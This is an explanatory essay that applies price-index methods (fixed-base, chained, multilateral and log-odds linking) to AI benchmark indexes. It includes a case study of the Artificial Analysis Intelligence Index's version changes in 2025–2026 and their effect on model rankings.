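The Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket at the two sets of prices ($50 against $40), and the Paasche index does the same for the new basket ($46 against $40). They differ because the household switched to tea when coffee became expensive. Neither basket is a better choice than the other, so the Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two results. The Törnqvist index gives nearly the same result by weighting each price ratio by the good's average share of spending. Agencies that have no data on quantities need formulas that use only prices, such as the Carli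 and Jevons indexes.

Statisticians also judge formulas by tests of consistency. Under the time reversal test, an index calculated forwards and then backwards must return to its starting point. The Carli index fails this test, and the economist Irving Fisher showed in 1922 that its errors always run upwards. He urged agencies not to use it.

The circularity test requires a formula to give the same change between two dates whether the change is calculated directly or through the dates in between. For example, the change from 2020 to 2022 must equal the change from 2020 to 2021 multiplied by the change from 2021 to 2022. A formula that passes gives the same result in a fixed-base index as in a chained one. The Jevons index passes, as does the Lowe index, which tracks the cost of one basket chosen in advance. The Laspeyres, Paasche, Fisher and Törnqvist indexes fail.

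Agencies mix these methods. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index*, the headline index uses a geometric mean within most categories of goods. The bureau then combines the categories with a modified Laspeyres formula, whose weights come from household spending surveys and are updated every January. It also publishes a chained version that uses the Törnqvist formula. That version needs spending data for the current month, which arrive late, so the bureau issues preliminary figures and then a final one about a year after that month.

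### Scores in place of quantities

To measure how much a country produces, statisticians reverse the roles of prices and quantities. They average the changes in quantities and use prices as the weights. In the coffee example, the household's consumption did not change when valued at the old prices but fell by 8% when valued at the new ones.

An AI index is closest to these output statistics, with tests in place of goods and scores in place of quantities. But test points have no prices, so the designers of the index have to choose how many points in science are worth one point in coding.

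The choice of weights can decide which model leads. Suppose one model scores 70 in coding and 50 in science, and a rival scores 55 and 68. With equal weights, the rival leads by 61.5 to 60. If coding counts for 60%, the rival trails by 60.2 to 62. AI indexes have no equivalent of the household spending surveys used to weight consumer price indexes, and a buyer of coding tools could reasonably prefer different weights from a university.

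The stated weights can also differ from the effective ones. If two tests have equal weight, and over a year the best score on one rises from 85 to 90 while the best score on the other rises from 10 to 70, the harder test accounts for 92% of the index's growth. Choosing which tests to include also sets the weights. An unweighted average of five coding tests and one science test gives coding five-sixths of the weight.

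The scale matters as much as the weights, as the scores of GPT-5 and Grok 4 on GPQA Diamond, Mock AIME and ARC-AGI-2 show.

| Way of averaging the three tests | GPT-5 compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| Average score | Equal (62.3 each) |
| Average log-odds | Practically equal (+0.01) |
| Average of the score ratios | 10% lower |
| Geometric mean of the score ratios | 13% lower |

The two methods that use ratios put GPT-5 well behind because a fall from 16% to 10% on ARC-AGI-2 is proportionally large, though only six points. Ratios suit quantities such as tonnes of steel, which have a true zero and no upper limit. Test scores have a ceiling, and a model that scores 20% isn't twice as capable as one that scores 10% in any obvious sense.

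A 1926 theorem by the economists Konüs and Byushgens, which Diewert and Shimizu set out, limits the choice of formula. If an index passes the circularity test, stays at the same level when no price changes, and does not depend on the units of measurement, it must be a geometric mean with constant weights. The same algebra holds for scores. A designer who wants to average a percentage, a chess-style rating and a number of hours, and to get the same result whether two models are compared directly or through other models, therefore has little choice but to use this formula.

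There are two objections to this conclusion. Fisher argued that constant weights are unrealistic, because comparisons of 1913 with 1914 and of 1913 with 1915 should each have their own weights. Diewert and Shimizu point out that a change of units also leaves a fixed-basket average unaffected if the designer restates the weights at the same time.

The theorem has a further gap for AI because it covers only units that differ by a constant factor, such as kilograms and pounds. Success and failure rates are not related this way. A rise from 90% to 95% multiplies the success rate by 1.06 but halves the failure rate, so a geometric mean of success rates will not agree with a geometric mean of failure rates. Log-odds avoid the choice between the two rates, because switching from successes to failures only changes the sign.

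### The life of a fixed base

Adding a new model to a fixed-base index never changes the score of an old one, and anyone with the tests and the weights can repeat the calculation. Models released far apart in time can be compared directly on identical tasks, without any error from chaining.

The drawback of this stability is that the index slowly stops moving as its tests reach their ceilings. If frontier scores rise 10 points a year on each of ten equally weighted tests, the index also rises 10 points a year. Once six tests have reached their ceilings, the same rate of progress on the other four raises the index by only 4 points a year. A reader of the chart would conclude that progress had slowed by more than half.

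Converting to log-odds can delay this effect, but it cannot help an index whose tests no longer cover what people use AI for. Price indexes have the same problem. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter for the manual's practical volume, describes how a sample of matched items becomes steadily less representative because new products can enter only as replacements for old ones. Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, cites an estimate that 2 or 3% of price quotes disappear each month in many economies. At 2.5% a month, about 22% of the original quotes would remain after five years.

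Comparisons of AI models lose matches in a similar way, so Epoch AI needed different tests for its two GPT comparisons. A fixed-base index of tests from 2020 would have shown almost no progress after 2023, and GPT-3 would have scored near zero on most of the tests in an index that began with the hard tests of 2025.

The choice of base also affects the results, as Diewert notes. If the index divides each score by the base model's score, the tests on which the base model did worst dominate. A rise from 2% to 60% on one test is a factor of 30, and a rise from 60% to 90% on another is a factor of 1.5. With the base model set to 100, the equally weighted average of the two is 1,575, almost all of which comes from the first test.

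### Joining an old test to a new one

When a product disappears from shops, price collectors need to add its replacement to the index without counting the difference in quality as inflation. If both products were on sale in the same month, the collectors can use the overlap method, which treats the price gap in that month as the value of the quality difference. After that, they follow only the new product's price.

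Often the old product disappears before its replacement arrives. The European Commission (2021) gives an example in which product A costs 50 in one month and disappears, and product B replaces it the next month at 58. Prices of three similar products rose by 9.92% between the two months, so B would have cost 58/1.0992, or 52.76, in the earlier month. That is 5.5% more than A, and statisticians count the difference as better quality.

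Both calculations depend on the price gap in the overlap month being a fair measure of the difference in quality. According to the IMF's draft chapter, it may not be, because shops often sell off old models cheaply to make way for new ones. An unusual price in a product's final month then affects the index for as long as the replacement stays in it.

Joining two AI tests works the same way. One or more models take both tests, and the ratio of their scores becomes the conversion factor for every later score on the new test. In the example below, four models have capabilities from 3 to 6, and scores follow the S-shaped curve with a slope of 1. The old test has difficulty 1 and the new one has difficulty 5. The last three columns each show an index that starts in the old test's percentage points and switches to the new test at the model with capability 3, 4 or 5.

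| Capability | Old test | New test | Joined at 3 | Joined at 4 | Joined at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 199 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 369 | 177 | 98 |
| 6 | 99.3% | 73.1% | 540 | 259 | 144 |

Joining the tests at capability 3 multiplies new scores by 88.1/11.9, or 7.4, and puts the final model at about 540. Joining them at capability 4 multiplies new scores by only 3.5 and puts the same model at about 259. The columns use the same models and tests and differ only in the date of the switch. *Controlling drift when extending index series of consumer price change over time* makes the same point about shop data, where different linking strategies lead to different measured inflation.

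This happens because the two tests are at opposite ends of their curves. Between capabilities 3 and 4, the old score rises by 8% of its value and the new one by 126%, so an index that switches early records a 126% gain for that step and one that switches late records 8%. Neither number is correct, because a ratio of percentages means something different at each point on the curve.

Joining in log-odds removes the problem in this example. The model at capability 3 has log-odds of 2 on the old test and −2 on the new one, so we add 4 to convert new scores to the old scale. The model at capability 4 has log-odds of 3 and −1, which also differ by 4. The final model has log-odds of 1 on the new test and therefore 5 on the old scale, whichever of the two models is used for the join.

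This works because both tests have the same slope. If the new test had a slope of 2, joining the tests at capability 3 would put the final model at 8, and joining them at capability 4 would put it at 7. The correct value is 5. The designer can correct for this if two models have been scored on both tests. Between those models, log-odds rise by 1 on the old test and by 2 on the new one, so halving the new log-odds before joining gives 5 again. An index therefore needs at least two models with clearly different scores on both tests, and more to check whether the straight-line conversion holds.

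Scoring errors in the overlap models make the join less accurate. If each test has 100 tasks, joining them with the model at capability 3 gives a standard error of about 0.44 units, nearly half the step from one model to the next. That error affects every comparison across the join, however good the later data are, but it cancels when both models come after the join. The model at capability 3 is the best choice for a single join because it is halfway between the two difficulties, so neither score is close to 0% or 100%. At capability 5, the model's score on the old test is so close to 100% that the standard error rises to 0.78.

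Scoring several models on both the old and new tests reduces the error, but once a company withdraws an old model, nobody outside the company can run it on the new test.

### Chain drift

Any index has to be joined to a new series whenever a test changes, but a chained index adds a link at every model release, so it can rise even when models have not improved.

Suppose three successive models take the same two tests. The first model scores 40 and 60, the second 60 and 40, and the third 40 and 60 again. From the first model to the second, the ratios of new to old scores are 1.5 and 0.667, which average 1.083. From the second to the third, the two ratios swap, so the average is again 1.083. Multiplying these links gives 1.174, a gain of 17%, although the third model has the same scores as the first.

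The average of ratios is the Carli formula, which fails the time reversal test because, under it, each of the two models is 8% better than the other. A geometric mean with fixed weights gives √(1.5 × 0.667) = 1 at every link, so the index stays at 100.

Diewert's rule of thumb is that the geometric mean of the ratios falls short of their average by about half their variance, measured relative to that average. The drift is therefore small when all the scores rise by similar proportions and grows as they move more unevenly.

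Statisticians define drift slightly differently. The US National Academies define it as any divergence between a chained index and a fixed-weight one that comes from linking with different weights. Under Diewert's stricter definition, drift occurs when prices return to their starting levels and the index doesn't. Diewert's is more useful here, because a chained index may differ from a fixed-base index for a good reason, such as better weights.

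Real AI models produce the same pattern, because successive leaders have different strengths. With the three scores for GPT-5 and Grok 4, the average of ratios puts GPT-5 10% below Grok 4 when Grok 4 is the base, but Grok 4 18% above GPT-5 when GPT-5 is the base. A chain that went from one to the other and back would rise 6%.

Random error has the same effect even if the models never change. Suppose an index contains many tests of 100 tasks each, and every model has a true success rate of 50% on all of them. The standard error of each score is 5 points, a tenth of the score. Dividing by a score that is too low by chance raises the ratio more than dividing by one that is too high lowers it, so the average ratio is about 1.01. Over a year, 4 links would add 4% to the index, 12 would add 13% and 24 would add 27%. If the true success rate were 10%, the drift would be more than 10% per link.

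If a chained index adds a link at every release, more frequent releases lead to more drift. A company that replaced one annual model with 12 small updates would appear to improve faster, even if the model at the end of the year were the same.

### Evidence from supermarkets

The best data on how the number of links affects a chained index come from checkout scanners. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2009), in *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, used 65 weeks of sales in 19 product categories from more than 100 Australian stores. They calculated each index from quarterly, monthly and weekly data, which gave 4, 14 and 64 links over the same period. The table shows the average price rise with sales of the same item combined across stores and the list of products kept fixed.

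| Data | Fisher, fixed base | Laspeyres, fixed base | Laspeyres, chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Monthly | 2.0% | 2.9% | 12.5% |
| Weekly | 2.0% | 3.8% | 169.1% |

The fixed-base figures barely depend on the data's frequency, but the chained Laspeyres index becomes useless with weekly data. For toilet paper, with stores treated separately, the chained index rose by 6.71% with quarterly links and by 11,855% with weekly ones. In the published version, *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes* (2011), the choice of period changed some chained results by as much as 46,464%.

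Sales promotions cause most of this. Diewert and Shimizu illustrate it with two products that both normally cost 1. One drops to half price for one period, and shoppers buy 5,000 units instead of 10. In the next period the price is back to normal, but shoppers have stocked up and buy only 1 unit. In the last period they buy 10 again, so all prices and quantities are the same as at the start.

The chained Laspeyres index ends at 1.87. It gives the price cut a small weight, because few people bought the product beforehand, and the price rise a huge weight, because 5,000 units had just been sold. The chained Paasche index ends at 0.51 because it does the reverse. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes use weights from both periods but still end 2% and 3% too low. Sales of a detergent in the Netherlands rose about a thousandfold when its price halved, so the example is realistic.

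The statistician Bohdan Szulc described this problem in 1983 and called the price movements "bouncing". Diewert recounts that the 2004 edition of the international manual still recommended chained Fisher or Törnqvist indexes, because its writers had not realized that even these better formulas could drift. In the Australian data, the chained Fisher index for toilet paper rose by 0.4% with quarterly links but fell by 1.4% with monthly links and 20.1% with weekly links.

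AI tests have no equivalent of shoppers who stock up, but a chained index can still drift if its weights change between links. Suppose the earlier models, which score (40, 60), (60, 40) and (40, 60), are compared using a geometric mean. If the first test has a weight of 75% for the first link and 50% for the second, the index rises by 22% and stays there, even though the third model has the same scores as the first. The geometric mean avoids drift only while the weights stay the same, so a designer who gives more weight to whichever skill has just improved will create an appearance of progress where there is none.

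Chaining works well when prices move smoothly in one direction. Diewert explains that under those conditions it narrows the gap between Laspeyres and Paasche, and it keeps more products in the comparison than a distant base would. At the AI frontier, most scores rise together over a year or two but often move in different directions from one release to the next. This is a good argument for linking once a year instead of at every release. Some price researchers have similarly compared each month only with the same month of the previous year, which avoids seasonal bouncing.

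### Comparing all models at once

A multilateral index avoids the choice between one base and a chain of links by using every available comparison. The GEKS method, named after Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc, began as a way to compare prices between countries, which have no natural order. Ivancic and colleagues applied it to months. They calculated a Fisher index between every pair of months from the products the two months had in common, then took each month in turn as the base and averaged the results with a geometric mean. The final index passes the circularity test, so it does not drift within the set of months.

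A small example, with numbers in log-odds, shows how this would work for AI. Evaluators dropped test A after model 2, when test C was new.

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
| B | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| C | | −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Among the first three models, using the tests each pair shares, model 2 averages 1.1 above model 1 and model 3 averages 1.0 above model 2, so chaining gives a gain of 2.1 from model 1 to model 3. Models 1 and 3 share only test B, where the gain is 1.9. GEKS averages the routes through each of the three models (1.9, 2.1 and 1.9), which gives 1.97. Doing the same for the other pairs gives 1.03 from model 1 to model 2 and 0.93 from model 2 to model 3. These add up to 1.97, apart from rounding, as the circularity test requires.

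A regression can do the same job. The time product dummy method estimates a quality level for each product and a price level for each month that together best fit all the prices. For AI, tests replace products and models replace months, so the regression estimates each test's difficulty and each model's capability. On these scores, it puts model 2 at 1.03 above model 1 and model 3 at 2.03 above model 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a related approach.

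Diewert and Shimizu recommend GEKS when few products come and go. When turnover is high, they recommend a regression or a similar statistical model, because GEKS gives a comparison based on one shared product as much weight as one based on a hundred. AI tests have high turnover, so the regression looks like the better choice. But no method could put the old and new tests on one scale if no model had taken both.

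The choice of method is not settled even for prices. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025) compared the leading options on 178 categories of consumer goods over eight years and note that no method is universally accepted.

### Revised history

The main drawback of a multilateral index is that new data change old results. When model 4 arrives, it adds another comparison between models 1 and 2, made through model 4, which gives a gain of 0.8. The GEKS gain from model 1 to model 2 then falls from 1.03 to 0.98, although nobody has retested either model.

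Statistical agencies generally don't revise published consumer price figures, because governments use them to adjust pensions, tax brackets and wages. Ivancic and colleagues therefore proposed a rolling window. Each month, the agency recalculates the index for the latest 13 months and uses only the change over the final month to extend the published series.

The extension problem is how to attach the new window to the old series. Diewert and Shimizu describe several competing solutions. An agency can link at the latest month, at the start of the window, in the middle, or with an average of all possible links. The statistician Bert Balk showed in 2024 that chain drift inevitably returns if old figures must stay unchanged as new data are added. Rolling windows usually make the drift much smaller. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, identifies the same difficulty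 for producer price and output indexes.

No pension depends on an AI index, so its designers can recalculate the entire history whenever new results arrive, which is usually the better choice for measuring pace. The risk is that people compare figures from different editions. A score published in March and one downloaded in September may be on slightly different scales, and that difference can be larger than a typical step between two releases. Designers can prevent most of this by dating every edition, keeping the old ones available, and recalculating past gains from a single edition. The US chained price index is a useful precedent because its users know that the first figures are preliminary.

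### Which method suits which question

The right index depends on how far apart the models are and whether the old figures have to stay the same.

| Question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is this month's model better than last month's? | Direct comparison on the same current tests | The gain is often smaller than the error |
| How much has the frontier gained in a year? | Fixed base, with tests on which both models score well away from 0% and 100% | Someone has to run new tests on the old model |
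| How much has it gained in five years or more? | Multilateral index in log-odds | Old results change, and the tests must connect through shared models |
| How can a published series continue without revisions? | Geometric mean with fixed weights, or log-odds, linked once a year with several overlap models | Errors from the links build up |
| Which model is best for one organization's work? | Fixed base, with weights that the organization chooses | The result may not apply to anyone else |

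## Rebasing a published index: Artificial Analysis, 2025 to 2026

Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its Intelligence Index, so the top score fell from 73 in December 2025 to 51 in January 2026 and was still only 53 in September. The same model, GPT-5.2, shared the top score in December and had it in January, and the best models of September were much stronger.

The index is a weighted average of test scores, with a maximum of 100. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model. When it changes the tests or the weights, it replaces the old scores with new ones and does not link the two scales. Each version is therefore a separate fixed-base index, and since February 2025 none has lasted more than six months.

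### Thirteen versions in 21 months

Version 2.0 ran from February 11 to August 4, 2025. The table lists later changes, mostly taken from the version history on Artificial Analysis's methodology page.

| Version | In use from | Added or upgraded | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | August 5, 2025 | IFBench (following instructions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500, AIME 2024 |
| 2.2 | August 6, 2025 | AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | |
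| 3.0 | September 2, 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA (office work in 44 occupations), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (research physics) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June 16, 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench |
| 4.1.1 | August 6, 2026 | New graders for three tests, newer τ³-Banking | |
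| 4.2 | September 4, 2026 | AA-Briefcase (business projects lasting several weeks), GDP.pdf (questions about long PDFs) | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September 7, 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | τ³-Banking |
| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September 2026 | New judges, new rating scales | |
| 5.0 | October 27, 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software), Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond (expert questions), revised CritPt and AA-Omniscience | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam |
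| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | Regraded CritPt | |

Version 2.1 lasted one day. In September 2026 a quoted score could have come from any of five versions.

Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench and GPQA Diamond because the best models had saturated them. VentureBeat reported at the time that the three tests dropped in January had long appeared in AI companies' marketing. None of the ten tests in version 3.0 remained in its original form in version 5.0, 14 months later. Only four tests carried over unchanged from version 4.3 to version 5.0, seven weeks later, and they make up 35% of the new index.

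The weights changed as well. Version 4.0 gave 25% each to coding, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools. Version 4.1 raised the share for agents to 34%, versions 4.2 and 4.3 set it at 30%, and version 5.0 returned to four equal categories, with some different names. GDPval-AA had the largest weight of any test in June, at 20%, but its weight was 10% in September and zero by the end of October.

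The share of private tests, whose tasks or answers AI companies cannot see, rose from about 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5.0. Private tests are harder to game, but outsiders must rely on the publisher to compare the old and new scales, because hardly anyone else can run an old model on the new tests.

Scores can also change when the graders change, though this is less visible. A program can check a number, but many of these tests ask for written answers, so Artificial Analysis uses other AI models to mark them. Companies retire those models too, which forced Artificial Analysis to replace two graders during version 4.0. In August, it changed the graders for three tests and reported that most models moved by less than a point. The leading models moved more. Claude Opus 5 had 61 points on version 4.1, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and 63 after the patch.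 Claude Fable 5 went from 60 to 62 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 59 to 61. These scores are rounded, so the true rises could be anywhere from just over one point to almost three. When Fable 5.1 took the lead on September 1, it was three points ahead of Opus 5, so the minor patch had raised the top models' scores by nearly as much as a new flagship raised the top score.

### Ratings inside the index

In GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, judges compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. AA-Briefcase also uses a checklist, with results converted to the same scale. A model rated 400 points above another should win about ten comparisons for each one it loses. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so the scale needs an anchor, a competitor whose rating is set to a chosen value.

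Changing only the anchor moves every rating by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The gaps did change in June 2026, when version 2 of GDPval-AA set human experts at 1000 but also introduced a panel of three AI judges and raised the limit on a model's turns from 100 to 250. The old ratings below come from the Artificial Analysis article on Fable 5's launch and an archived copy of the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*.

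| Model | Old rating | New rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1932 | 1818 | −114 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 1638 | −252 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 1531 | −238 |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 42 points to 180, which raises its expected share of wins from 56% to 74%. Some of this increase may come from better measurement, since a longer turn limit gives a strong model more room to show what it can do. Someone who knew only that the scale had a new anchor would have shifted every old rating by the same number, which would have left the gap at 42 points.

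Artificial Analysis re-anchored GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase in version 4.2. In version 4.3.2, it anchored GDPval-AA to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at a score of 1600 and kept AA-Briefcase anchored to GPT-5.5 (at medium effort) at a score of 1000.

To include an AA-Briefcase rating in the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2000, so a rating of 1000 becomes 25% and October's leading rating of 1812 becomes 66%. The test has a weight of 15%, so a gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating on the day the model joins the index so that the model's index score doesn't change every time a new competitor arrives. But the rating on a model's page can then differ from the one used in its index score, as Raschka (2026) notes.

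### Linking the versions

Building a continuous series requires models with scores from both before and after each version change. For version 3.0, Aigazine, a small news site, lists scores of 73 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and 70 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the last days of version 4.0, Artificial Analysis published Fable 5's launch score, and MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) has a June 7 snapshot of the other models. Most of the later scores come from Artificial Analysis's announcements of version 4.1 in June and version 4.3 in September.

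| Change | Model | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 51 | −22 | 0.70 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 | 0.70 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | −4.9 | 0.92 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 | 0.91 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 | 0.91 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 | 0.80 |
| | MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 | 0.80 |
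| | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 | 0.78 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 | 0.85 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 51 | −10 | 0.84 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 | 0.83 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 | 0.80 |
| 4.3 to 5.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 | 1.08 |

The first link, from version 3.0 to version 4.0, looks consistent for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, whose scores fell by amounts within a point of each other. Gemini 3 Pro fits less well. It tied with GPT-5.2 on version 3.0 but came third on version 4.0, behind Opus 4.5's 49, so its score fell by about 24 points or more.

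The change from 4.0 to 4.1 varied much more between models. The top three lost about five points each, while the four below them lost between 7.5 and 12. Version 4.1 gave more weight to long tasks with tools, and the top three were presumably better at these, an advantage the old index hardly showed. MEO Advisors' snapshot doesn't list effort settings, so part of DeepSeek's difference could come from a different setting. A link based on the top three adds 5.2 points to later scores and a link based on all seven adds 8.1, so the choice changes the linked score of every later model by about three points.

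The next table shows the leader's score converted back to the version 3.0 scale, with each link estimated from models near the frontier. An additive link reverses the average score difference at each version change. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on version 5.0, that means subtracting 4 and then adding 10.7, 5.2 and 21.5, which gives about 91. A ratio link divides by the average ratio at each change. A log-odds link treats the index score as a success rate and shifts its log-odds.

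| Date | Leader | Version | Published | Additive | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 51 | 73 | 73 | 72 |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | 4.0 | 65 | 86 | 93 | 82 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.1.1 | 66 | 91 | 100 | 85 |
| September 7 | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 53 | 90 | 101 | 84 |
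| October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.0 | 58 | 91 | 102 | 85 |

The published top score fell by 15 points over these ten months, but all three linked series rise, by 12, 18 or 29 points depending on the method. The ratio series is wrong by the end because it passes 100, the maximum on the version 3.0 scale. The log-odds series can't pass 100, but it treats an average of ten different tests as a single test, which is only roughly right. The total gain is therefore uncertain, but it is clear that scores rose and that most of the gain came between January and June.

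The last link is the weakest because it depends on a single model. GPT-6 Astra's score rose four points when version 5.0 arrived. The score of GLM-5.3, an open model, fell at least ten points, from 42 or more on version 4.3 to 32 on version 5.0 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The two changes differ by at least 14 points, about as much as the frontier gained while version 4.0 was in use.

Shifting every score by the same amount cannot fix this, because version 5.0 also stretched the scale. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings were 10 points apart on version 4.3 and are 20 points apart on version 5.0. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the spread grew from 20 points to 29. Artificial Analysis reported that open models "fall further behind in v5", with a gap to the leader of 12 points instead of 3. Much of that widening could come from the new tests, since the gap between GPT-6.1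 Sol's two settings also doubled.

### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, when the index was at version 4.1.1. Users soon reported, correctly, that Astra had only tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On release day, Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quoted the original Artificial Analysis text, which put both models at 61, five points below Fable 5.1. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* preserves a summary that also describes "similar performance".

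In version 4.2, released the next day, Astra was four points ahead of Sol. In version 4.3, released on September 7, Astra was six points ahead of Sol and tied with Fable 5.1 at 53. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 9, reports the six-point gain without mentioning the tie. In the same week, Astra's lead over Sol on the company's separate Coding Agent Index grew from two points to seven.

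The published results for each test show where the six points came from. The last column gives each difference multiplied by the test's weight in version 4.3, assuming Artificial Analysis converts GDPval-AA ratings the same way as AA-Briefcase ratings.

| Test | Weight | Astra compared with Sol | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | +41 points | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | +19 points | +1.9 |
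| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about +90 rating points | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | about +9 points | +0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | +4 points | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | +4 points | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | about −45 rating points | −0.2 |

These add up to about 5.7 points, so the other four tests added little. About 3.4 points came from four tests that were not in the index on September 3: Terminal-Bench 4.0, AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf. Astra's better AA-Omniscience results would already have been worth about two points on version 4.1.1, so Astra must have lost roughly that much on that version's other tests to finish level with Sol.

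The table shows one of those losses, on GDPval-AA, where Astra did worse than Sol. Version 4.2 cut that benchmark's weight from 20% to 10%. Astra took 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, so it may have done less work on each task. Astra's presentation was also worse than Sol's on AA-Briefcase, although its overall rating was higher.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, it said it had been working on version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent major launches. But the frontier was moving so quickly that it felt it needed to release an interim update immediately. It wanted harder and more realistic tasks, more private tests to prevent gaming, and a replacement for the saturated GPQA Diamond. Three days later it added that each change in versions 4.2 and 4.3 "stands on its own merits".

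Critics in online discussions objected to the timing. One agreed that Astra was far better than Sol and that the old index was flawed, but thought it unscientific to change the index in this way. Another said the update would have looked better before the launches of Fable 5.1 and Astra, but acknowledged that Artificial Analysis might reply that no date is perfect when releases come so fast. A third suggested that Artificial Analysis commit to a fixed schedule.

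The critics are right that if a publisher looks for faults in its index only when the results surprise it, it will tend to find the faults that produced the surprise, and the index will drift toward what people already believed. This can happen even if the new tests are better, as they may well be, and without any intent to favor a company. Version 4.2 still ranked Anthropic's model first, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to favor OpenAI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids this kind of selective revision in its consumer price index by updating the weights every January, whatever the latest figures show.

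The episode mattered less for the pace of the frontier than for OpenAI. Fable 5.1 held or shared the top score on all three versions, so the running maximum had the same leader throughout. Astra's own gain, however, was zero, four or six points depending on the date checked.

### What a publisher should release at each rebasing

Most of the trouble in the linked series comes from missing overlap scores. At each change, a publisher should test a dozen or more models on both versions and publish both sets of scores to one decimal place. The models should range from the leader down to much weaker ones, because testing only the top three would have missed the disagreement in June. They should also include open models, which companies cannot withdraw. Fable 5 was unavailable to customers on the day version 4.1 came out, and Artificial Analysis could list the model only because it had been tested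 earlier.

Second, the publisher should release old-version scores for new models for at least a few months after the change, so that readers can check whether a link still holds for models that did not exist when it was made. Astra has an old-version score only because it came out a day before the switch. Artificial Analysis still runs GPQA Diamond, IFBench and τ³-Banking on new models, but it has stopped reporting MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, so it no longer has all the results needed to give a new model a version 3.0 score.

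Tests eventually become useless, and building replacements is hard. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the field has much clearer methods for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests at the frontier. This is a good reason to expect more rebasing and to budget for the overlap each time.

Publishers should also keep dated snapshots of every version, as Raschka does in his gallery of open model designs. He stores the version 4.3.2 scores from October 24 separately from the version 5.0 scores he collected in early November, and marks a model as missing if it has no score on the newer version. Of the 87 models in his gallery with a page on the Artificial Analysis site, only 15 had a version 5.0 total. If a chart had filled the gaps with version 4.3.2 scores, many models' rankings would have depended on when they were last tested.

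Alongside version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched a second product, the Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. It is better suited than the Intelligence Index to measuring the pace of progress, and it lets Artificial Analysis change the Intelligence Index's tests as often as buyers need.

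## Placing all models on one scale

Each new version of the Artificial Analysis index starts a new scale, so anyone who wants a long series has to estimate how the scales relate. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses a method from educational testing to place models on one scale. It keeps old tests in the calculation after the best models have saturated them, adds new tests as they appear, and estimates one capability value for each model from whichever tests that model took.

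### How examiners compare students who sat different exams

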